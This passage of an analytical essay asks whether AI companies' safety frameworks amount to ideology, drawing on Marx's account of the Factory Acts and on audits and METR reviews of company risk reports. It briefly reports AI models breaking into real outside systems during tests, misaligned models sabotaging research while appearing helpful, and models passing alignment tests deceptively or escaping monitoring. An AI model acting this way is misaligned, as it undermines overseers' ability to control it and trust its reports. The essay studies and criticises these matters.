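Ceremony explains why the frameworks are similar without assuming that anyone is lying. Like ideology, its main benefit is legitimacy, but Meyer and Rowan did not tie it to ownership or class. Public hospitals and government departments have the same reasons to adopt respectable procedures, so a state-owned AI laboratory might write much the same framework. If the theory is also right that daily work changes little, a framework that repeatedly made engineers stop what they were doing would be hard to reconcile with it.

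Companies may also regulate themselves to forestall law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. In their model, citizens have to spend time and money to obtain a regulation, so companies can prevent one by voluntarily improving until what citizens would still gain from it is no longer worth the effort. They tested the idea on American industry's releases of toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which the economists took as a sign that regulation was more likely.

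On this account, the commitment has to be real, or citizens would still find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. Nobody has to be mistaken, since citizens may know that the voluntary measures are weaker than a law would be. This contradicts the ideology reading, in which people stop demanding more because they misunderstand what they have. The account also conflicts with Karnofsky's hope that voluntary safeguards would make laws easier to pass, though both could be right about different rules. A voluntary test might make it easier to require that test everywhere, but harder to win support for limits on deployment.

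### Turning the charge on the critics

The aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" during the French Revolution to name a science of ideas. He and his colleagues wanted to show how circumstances shape people's minds, yet, as Eagleton observes, they treated their own reason as free from this influence. Critics of AI companies could make the same mistake about themselves. Academics need grants and publications, advocacy groups need donors, and both attract attention by exposing a powerful company.

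A Marxist could reply that such biases are not ideology, because the critics do not help to stabilise the economic order. But Steinhoff's account of companies benefiting from outside research on AI ethics suggests that they might. Criticism that leads to a better-written framework without changing who controls the models might serve the companies quite well.

Suspecting the critics' motives proves no more than suspecting the companies'. In both cases, it helps to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. Haslanger (2020) makes a related point about consciousness raising, in which people compare their experiences and come to see their society in a new way. She thinks it can justify criticism only under certain conditions, because a practice may feel like an awakening without giving anyone good grounds for their new beliefs.

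Cohen, despite his sympathy for Marx, complained that Marxists rarely say what would count against their explanations, such as the claim that the state exists to protect capitalism. Laws that favour employers seem to fit this claim, and although welfare services and legal protections for trade unions seem to count against it, its defenders can nearly always find some indirect way in which these help capitalism too. Cohen thought such arguments might sometimes be correct, but that each one needed evidence. Someone who claims that AI companies' safety frameworks serve the companies' interests can explain away counterevidence in the same way, by saying that a weak framework leaves a company free and a strict one wins it trust.

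The charge of ideology becomes falsifiable if the critic states in advance who holds the misleading belief, what flaw it hides or excuses, and how it spread. For example, a critic might claim that a developer's staff accept a release because they believe the company's safety framework covers all serious harms, and that they believe this because managers reward people who say it. The claim would be wrong if the staff knew what the framework omits, if telling them didn't change whether they accepted the release, or if the belief were just as common where nobody gained by expressing it. This claim is much narrower than Marx's, since it could be true of one company without explaining why capitalism survives.

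## What would tell the readings apart

To call a safety framework ideology in Marx's sense is to make four separate claims:

1. The content of the framework misleads people in the owners' favour.
2. The people who bear the costs of deployment accept it because of that misleading content.
3. Their acceptance helps deployment continue.
4. This effect helps explain why the framework exists or keeps its form.

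If any of the four is false, the framework is not ideology. It may reassure people without misleading them, or mislead so clumsily that nobody believes it. People may believe it but their opinion makes no difference, for instance because their employer has already chosen the product. Or the belief may suit the company by luck, as the masters in Elster's example benefited from a mistake their dependants made unprompted.

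The charge therefore needs a lot of evidence. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 per cent confident of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

It also matters who accepts a framework. The risk of a catastrophe falls on everybody, while lost jobs and bargaining power fall mainly on particular groups of workers. If a framework persuaded only investors and officials, as Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's findings suggest it might, their acceptance would not explain why other people put up with the risk or the losses.

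### A framework can bind and still legitimise

None of the four claims is about whether the developer keeps its rules. A framework may bind the developer when compliance is costly, make deployment appear legitimate, do both, or do neither.

| | Legitimises deployment | Does not legitimise deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Binds | The company delays or changes a product, and people accept the product partly for that reason | The company delays or changes a product, but outsiders don't notice or aren't impressed |
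| Does not bind | The company does what it would have done anyway, but people feel reassured | The document affects neither the company nor its audience |

A framework that sometimes binds a company may legitimise deployment better than one that never does, because a company that never stopped for anything would probably find it hard to keep people's trust. Neither a delayed release nor a broken promise, then, necessarily settles whether the critics are right.

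Whether a framework binds a company matters to the claim that the framework misleads people. If the company follows its rules, people who trust it to do so are not mistaken. A critic then has to name some other false belief that even perfect compliance would not correct, such as the belief that "safe enough to release" covers job losses.

A company may also obey one rule for years and drop another as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether each commitment binds the company.

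### Marx on the Factory Acts

In *Capital*, Marx studied Britain's Factory Acts, which restrained factory owners and may also have made their business more acceptable. The Acts limited the working hours of children, young people and women, and in practice they often limited men's hours too, because most factory processes needed everyone's labour.

Parliament passed five early laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, so they bound nobody. According to UK Parliament, the Act of 1831 again had no enforcement procedures. After 1833 there were inspectors, but mill owners found a way round them. The law limited young people to 12 hours of work within a permitted day of 15, and owners could start and stop each person's hours whenever they liked. With workers constantly coming and going, inspectors could not tell how long anybody had worked.

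The Ten Hours Act took effect in May 1848, and many owners openly defied it. The inspectors prosecuted, but magistrates, often mill owners themselves, acquitted the offenders. A cotton spinner called Eskrigge devised a shift scheme and sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using it. Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In February 1850 a high court found that the wording of the law made its restriction on such schemes meaningless.

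After workers held threatening meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, Parliament passed a compromise that August. The new law let young people and women work up to 10½ hours on weekdays, but only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and with shared mealtimes. This ended the shift schemes, because an inspector now needed little more than a clock to detect a violation.

That limit reduced the unpaid, or surplus, labour that employers received. In Marx's wage example, 6 of the worker's 12 hours are unpaid. If a law cut the day to 10½ hours, and the wage and the pace of work stayed the same, the unpaid part would fall by a quarter, from 6 hours to 4½. In practice, many employers recovered part of the loss by cutting wages. But the worker would still see no sign of the remaining 4½ unpaid hours on payday, so the law could bind employers without correcting the mistaken belief about wages.

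### Why the potters asked for a law

Marx thought competition would stop individual owners from shortening the working day on their own. Part of his evidence was that 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, had asked the government for "some legislative enactment" on child labour. The firms deplored its effects but said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them.

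Other records confirm the request, but it was probably made before the beginning of 1863, the date Marx gives. According to Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, the official record of an 1864 Commons debate, the firms' petition also asked for a commission of inquiry, and one was already at work in 1862. The minister in charge of the bill thought it might be the first time masters had begun a campaign to protect workers from excessive hours.

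Marx also describes how Cooksley of Bristol, which made nails and chains, adopted the factory rules voluntarily, before a law required it. Neighbouring works then enticed its boys to carry on working for them after 6 p.m. In Blackburn, cotton manufacturers agreed to shorten their hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. The richer firms used the lower output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, which then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. AI developers who argue that stopping alone would achieve little describe a similar problem. But Cooksley's example also shows that a firm could keep a costly rule alone, at least for a while.

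The potters had other reasons to want a law. In September 1863 the magazine Once a Week reported that they could not control the workmen whom the children assisted. Many of these men stayed away early in the week, then kept the children working late to catch up, so a law would have restrained the workmen as well as their employers. Large firms could also gain from regulation because, as Marx noted, the cost of complying drove out small competitors.

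When the government introduced its bill, the potters' allies in Parliament objected to its main provision, which combined half-time work with schooling for younger children. They preferred the rules for mines, which allowed full-time work from the age of ten and which school inspectors had found largely useless for education. One of them, the MP H. R. Grenfell, insisted in the debate that this was consistent with the original petition, as Hansard records. The firms may well have been sincere, since an industry can want a law and still resist the version that would change most.

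Marx scorned manufacturers who called such rules impossible to follow. The earthenware makers had protested the loudest, but within sixteen months of coming under the Act in 1864 they had solved every problem they had complained of. They improved their stoves and produced more at no extra cost. AI developers who make similar claims may be right that some safeguards are beyond present technology, but their claims prove little until someone has had to try to build them.

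### What the law did for the factory system

Marx describes the effect on the ruling classes most clearly. Between 1853 and 1860 the regulated industries prospered and their workers' health improved. Masters who had fought limits on the working day for decades began to contrast their own mills with trades that were still unregulated, and economists presented the need for a legal working day as a discovery of their science. Several MPs praised the earlier laws in the debate on the pottery bill, and one of them, Sir Francis Crossley, admitted that he had once feared them.

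The effect on workers is less clear. In the 1864 inaugural address of the International Working Men's Association, Marx wrote that the English working class had never seemed "so thoroughly reconciled to a state of political nullity" as in the years after 1848. He attributed this to the defeat of the Continental revolutions, the emigration of activists to the goldfields, and the temporary attraction of more work and better wages, rather than to shorter hours, and he described the Ten Hours Act as a victory for the workers. Two years later the International called limits on working hours a precondition for any further progress towards emancipation and demanded an eight-hour day, so some workers evidently took the concession as a reason to ask for more.

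A historian could look for a pacifying effect by comparing political activity in trades that came under the Acts early with that in trades covered later. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that well-organised workers won regulation first.

The Factory Acts fail the test for ideology mainly because of their origin. Marx attributed them to the workers' campaign and to a quarrel between landowners and manufacturers over grain tariffs, which gave the workers allies. He also thought overwork was exhausting the labour force much as farming had exhausted the soil, so the state had to limit hours just as farmers had to spread guano. Lord Shaftesbury, a veteran campaigner, also helped bring about the pottery law. According to Hansard, he told the House of Lords in July 1863 that he had moved for the inquiry two years earlier.

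The compromise of 1850 comes closest to an attempt at legitimation, because inspectors had just warned the government that hostility between the classes had become extreme. But the government calmed people by giving them something they wanted. A real concession can stabilize an unequal order without anyone holding a false belief about it, as in the economists' model in which companies clean up just enough to prevent regulation.

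The comparison with AI is limited because Parliament imposed the Factory Acts and inspectors enforced them, whereas a developer writes, interprets and amends its own framework. A developer deciding whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold is in a position rather like Eskrigge's as a magistrate, though it may publish its reasons.

### Evidence that fits every reading, and evidence that does not

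Several facts that people cite about safety frameworks are about as likely on one reading as on another, so they cannot decide between them:

- The company published the framework. It would do so whether it wanted to restrain itself, reassure the public or both.
- The authors are sincere. That counts against deliberate deception but not against ideology in Engels's sense.
- The company profits from being trusted. Honest companies do too.
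- Rival companies have similar frameworks. They may be facing the same dangers, copying one another, or responding to the same commercial pressures.
- The company calls for regulation in general terms. The potters did that, and then disputed the details.

The observations in the table below would be more useful, because each is more likely on one answer than on the other.

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
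|---|---|---|
| Does the content mislead in the owners' favour? | Readers think a finding of safety covers harms that the framework omits | Readers can name the main omissions |
| Do people who bear the costs accept deployment because of it? | Acceptance rises when they read the framework and falls back when they learn what it omits | Neither makes any difference |
| Does their acceptance help deployment continue? | Officials drop a proposed limit because voters feel reassured | Deployment goes ahead just as fast where people distrust the developer |
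| Does this effect explain the framework? | Internal drafts show that the company kept wording because it reassured people | The company keeps accurate wording that costs it trust |
| Does the framework bind? | The company gives up revenue to follow a rule when nothing else forces it to | The company weakens a rule that is about to apply |

Compliance is easy to mistake for acceptance. In 1848 mill owners produced about half a dozen petitions in which workers complained that the Ten Hours Act oppressed them. When questioned, the petitioners said that their employers had extorted the signatures. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, and his assistants then asked 10,270 men in 181 factories what they wanted, and about 70 per cent favoured ten hours. Most of the men who were working longer said they would rather work ten hours for less pay, but that others would take their jobs if they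 refused the longer hours. Horner was trying to enforce the Act, so some of them may have told him what he hoped to hear. Even so, his survey was better evidence of what they wanted than the petitions or the hours they worked. The number of people who use a chatbot, or who stay at an AI company, is equally weak evidence of whether they think the chatbot's release was justified.

An experiment could measure acceptance more directly. Suppose researchers describe a new model to four randomly assigned groups of people and ask whether the company should release it. The first group reads only the description, and 40 per cent say yes. The second also reads the company's safety framework, and 55 per cent say yes. The third reads the framework and a list of the harms it omits, and 42 per cent say yes. The fourth reads the list without the framework, and 38 per cent say yes.

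In these invented results, the framework raises acceptance by 15 points. The list of omissions lowers it by only 2 points among people who have not seen the framework, but by 13 among people who have. Most of the framework's effect therefore depended on readers not knowing what it left out, as the ideology reading predicts. Without the fourth group, the researchers could not rule out that the list would have put readers off just as much whether or not they had seen the framework.

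Evidence about where the commitments come from is most informative when accuracy and reassurance conflict. When a company learns that an accurate passage alarms readers, it can keep the passage or soften it, and a long record of such choices would show which aim the company usually puts first. Researchers could also compare companies' documents with those of laboratories that sell nothing. If the documents were the same, the need to protect sales would probably not explain them.

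To judge whether a commitment binds a company, it matters how much the company loses by keeping it. Marx thought that factory legislation stopped at the point where it would threaten capital itself. Doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but a law requiring this would have ruined thousands of small employers, and Parliament did not pass one. On this view, owners may accept rules that reduce their profits, but not rules that threaten the business itself. A short delay to one product is therefore consistent with Marx's theory, but it would be much harder for him to explain a company giving up its main product for years while competitors sold theirs.

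Small exceptions also matter. One inspector calculated that a mill owner could gain 5 hours and 40 minutes a week by starting a little early, finishing a little late and trimming every meal break. That added about 27 working days a year without changing the official limit. Adding up a safety framework's exemptions and changed definitions could likewise show whether its main rule has stayed the same while its effect has shrunk.

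### An illustration with numbers

Hypothetical probabilities can illustrate the question of whether a developer's rules bind. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that they do, then learns that the developer has made a costly halt and has also weakened a rule before it applied.

If the rules bind, the probability of a costly halt is 0.6 rather than 1, because the developer may never build a model that comes near a threshold. If the rules do not bind, the probability is 0.2, because the developer might halt for another reason, such as a break-in or pressure from a regulator. A costly halt therefore triples the odds that the rules bind (0.6 / 0.2 = 3).

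If the rules bind, the probability that a developer weakens one is 0.3, because even a conscientious developer may discover that a rule was badly written. If they do not bind, the probability is 0.6. The ratio of the two is 0.5, so learning that a rule was weakened halves the odds that the rules bind.

| What the observer knows | Odds that the rules bind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
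| Only the halt | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Only the weakened rule | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Both | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

With both pieces of evidence, the odds are 1 × 3 × 0.5, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. The two events largely cancel out, so they would not settle an argument. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would end at only 27 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent is not the chance that the framework is ideology, because a framework that does not bind may also fail to persuade anybody.

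Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the halt and the weakened rule are independent under each reading. An observer who already knew whether the rules bind would then not change their estimate of the chance of a weakened rule after learning of the halt. But a single dangerous model could easily lead to both. In that case, the observer should keep the ratio for the halt, but estimate how likely a weakened rule is after a halt under each reading.

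The result can move in either direction. Suppose that a halt is so painful for a developer with binding rules that the chance of it weakening a rule afterwards rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the chance for a developer whose rules do not bind stays at 0.6. A weakened rule is then less strong evidence that the rules do not bind, and the final odds that they do are 3 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Suppose instead that developers whose rules do not bind tend to halt for show and then quietly remove the rule. If their chance of weakening it after a halt is 0.9, and the chance for the others stays at 0.3, the odds are 3 × (0.3 ÷ 0.9), or 1 to 1, and the observer is back at 50 per cent.

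If a company delays a release only until it has rewritten the rule the release would have broken, the delay is part of the rewriting and should not also count as a costly halt.

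## Whether the companies' statements are accurate

Calling a framework ideology means claiming, first, that its content misleads people in the owners' favour. Several outside groups have checked what AI companies publish about safety and found different kinds of faults.

A company makes a false statement if it says that every customer's messages pass through a filter when some do not. It breaks a promise if it says it will publish its test results and never does. It misleads by omission if everything it says is true but it leaves out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion.

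Unlike false statements and broken promises, misleading omissions resemble Marx's example of the wage, which hides workers' unpaid hours without any false statement. If critics found only false statements and broken promises, they could call them lies, mistakes or breaches without needing a theory of ideology to explain them.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that all sixteen companies had kept these commitments.

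The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only through material it had published itself by 31 December 2024.

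The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 out of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent fits their other results. Of the other five companies, three earned two of the three points and two can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. The next weakest area, at 34.4 per cent, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

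These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct, so they don't prove whether a company kept its promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The scoring was also sometimes lenient. The commitment on marking AI-generated images and sound averaged 92.2 per cent, largely because companies that produce neither passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

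What the companies left out is better evidence of whether their disclosures favour them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. OpenAI had the highest total score but earned no point for reporting its model's limitations. No company earned a point for helping citizens understand the technology and its effects. But every company except Apple described uses for which its model was unsuitable, so the disclosures were not all favourable.

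The companies have disclosed much more since 2024, particularly about security. Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls in May 2025, and by 2026 it was publishing risk reports that outsiders reviewed. The companies would probably score higher if the study were repeated, though partly because laws in Europe and the United States now push them to publish some of this material.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

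The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports grades from a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts, who assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded the companies from A to F in each area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

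| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety here means a company's strategy, research and internal controls for preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival. The reviewers found the existing attempts "entirely inadequate".

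Most of these grades concern the quality of a company's practices, so a bad grade does not show that the company misled anyone. For example, the institute told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which they had not written and so could not have used to mislead people. In the one finding that does concern accuracy, the institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It did not include Anthropic in this finding, although it listed Anthropic among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause.

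If the finding is right, it is evidence of safetywashing, but it does not show that true statements about safety mislead readers.

The institute is not a neutral judge. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The index's indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Mistral, which came last, did not answer. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also earns credit directly and gives the reviewers more evidence to reward.

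These two indicators are in the information-sharing area, so they should have little effect on the grades for frameworks and existential safety. Those grades depend more on the reviewers' judgement, and some of the reviewers are outspoken critics of the industry. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results.

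### A low rating and the evidence for it

METR's reviews come closer to testing a particular statement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research while appearing to help with it. The rating covered the models Anthropic had by 15 July.

To support the rating, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It then argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It was least confident that they would work against pervasive misalignment it had failed to notice, where it thought them only "somewhat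 likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore relied heavily on the models' limited abilities and on Anthropic's tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

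A surveyor could similarly agree that a stone building is unlikely to burn down while doubting that its smoke alarms work. Such doubts matter more for AI because each new model is usually more capable than the last, and once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety case has to rest on the tests and safeguards that METR found weak. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a rating of "low" whether or not the risk was low, the rating gives no reason for reassurance.

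Better tests may not be available yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to do so in training. Cotra also observes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. A company's safety rating is therefore hard to prove false, even when the evidence for it is poor.

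METR saw examples in the internal version of Anthropic's report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader who believed only what Anthropic wrote in the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. This omission is the closest parallel to Marx's wage example in METR's October review. Anthropic may have had a good reason for it, since examples of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it.

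The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. A company trying to hide the weakness of its evidence would hardly have let METR publish that verdict. METR also does not always find such faults. In March, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, generally represented the evidence clearly.

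### Errors that came to light

Outsiders and Anthropic's own staff have also found plain mistakes. Anthropic's February risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low, partly because of a survey about how staff used its models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. It accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

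On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Anthropic attributed the gap to the number of transcripts and its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff discovered the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

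A longer lapse affected the filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to stop its models helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For those eleven months, anyone who took the announcement to mean that the filters covered every user was wrong. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August report, and The Next Web considered it the most serious item there. Zvi noted that the same report also describes AI agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

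### Accurate sentences, incomplete pictures

Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research is the clearest case of one that was accurate but incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

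The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2 or how uncertain Anthropic was. The omissions did not all favour the company, because Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would have reassured people.

The rate matters because Anthropic's framework treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger and sets a threshold for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

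For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This fits its stated worries about a race, but the information would also be valuable to its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, whereas Marx's worker can't see from his wage that some of his hours are unpaid. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence would have worried them.

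Anthropic also chose a favourable explanation when it wrote to Congress about the break-ins. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it told members that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. The misconfiguration was real and explains how the models reached outside systems, but it does not explain what they did there, which is the part that bears on their goals. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, after Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included it in a list of complaints.

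Anthropic's leaders are more forthcoming in some settings than in others. Amodei has written at length about catastrophic risks. But according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans. The closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is a severe critic and chose the example to make a case against the company. Still, viewers of that interview would have learned much less about Amodei's worries than readers of his essays, and the essays probably reached fewer people.

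### Haste, deceit or ideology

Five of these faults made Anthropic or its models look safer than they were: the missed break-in, the gap in the filters, the withheld examples, the letter to Congress and, probably, the miscounted survey answer. If each fault had been equally likely to favour the company or count against it, all five would favour it only about once in 32 cases (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

The true odds are much less striking. A search that misses transcripts can only undercount incidents, and a filter that fails to run can only make the safeguards weaker than people think. Reviewers also look for risks that a company has understated, and have little reason to report that it was too hard on itself. Even people with no commercial interest make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues published two different averages for the same commitment. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no company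 scored above C- for existential safety. This was true, but it made the companies the institute was criticising look better than their grades, because most readers would assume that one had earned a C- when the best grade was D+.

Haste and incompetence explain the missed incident, the survey and the filters well enough. Anthropic itself disclosed the missed incident and the filters, although a company that needed people to keep believing the error would have had reason to keep quiet.

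The omissions are better evidence that the content misleads, because Anthropic had the missing material when it published. But if its staff left something out to reassure people, that would be deceit rather than ideology in Engels's sense, since they would have known their motive. The ideology reading fits best if they sincerely believed "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary, partly because it suited the company. The published documents are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also come mostly from Anthropic, which gives outsiders unusually good access, so they are weak evidence of how often more secretive companies leave things out.

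All these faults concern how dangerous the models are or how well the safeguards work, whereas in Marx's account the wage hides who gains from the work. The two broad assessments were unlikely to find an omission of that kind, because they cover largely the same topics as the frameworks. None of the institute's 37 indicators covers wages, job losses or who owns the models. Among the 30 indicators for the White House commitments, the closest is whether a company supports education and training that help students and workers "prosper from the benefits of AI". A company could earn full marks in both assessments and still mislead people in the way that critics influenced by Marx describe.

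## Whether the commitments hold when they are costly

The safeguards Anthropic added in May 2025 were expensive, but the company could sell its model once they were in place. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had rules that could have stopped them from building or selling their best models. Anthropic removed its rule before it applied. OpenAI slowed down for several weeks, released the model, and later cancelled the next one.

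### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI points out that this implied the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language.

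Every version made some exception for what rivals did, and Anthropic widened the exception over time.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead with weaker protections |
|---|---|
| First (2023) | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe |
| Second | If another developer had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections |
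| 3.0 (February 2026) | By default, for the most demanding protections, unless other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

GovAI concludes that the old commitments were always conditional in principle. But the change of default matters when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. In that case, the pause would have remained in place under the second version, because Anthropic would have had no grounds for using the exception, whereas under version 3.0 it may continue. Even the new appendix on competitors, which contains two promises to delay work on models that can automate AI research, makes those promises depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

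Version 3.0 also removed an obligation that would have applied sooner. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For such models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but does not promise to make one itself.

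Keeping the old promise could have been a far greater burden on Anthropic than running filters, because the company might have had to stop developing future models while its rivals continued. Its reasons for dropping the promise were the collective action problem and the pressure the old rule put on staff to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

GovAI's first reaction to the change was negative, but it came to accept most of this reasoning. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot, so GovAI preferred dropping the promise openly. But Anthropic could also have kept the promise for dangers that don't depend on rivals, such as sabotage by its own models, and made only the rest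 conditional. GovAI itself thinks Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

Critics call the change a broken promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before a pause was required, so it did not fail to do anything that was already due. That hardly helps anyone who had relied on the promise, for instance by taking a job at the company. GovAI also faults Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was. But GovAI, which had studied the promise closely, was less troubled than some other critics, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

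Anthropic weakened a rule that it expected to become very expensive, which is evidence that the rule did not bind the company. The Future of Life Institute also listed Anthropic among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change alone did not leave any current model less protected.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had adopted its own competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. To do so, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

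The clause requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above its rival's level, so it does not allow companies to undercut one another indefinitely, but it could still allow a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's scored 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. It might well judge this to be true of misuse, since attackers could already use the rival's model.

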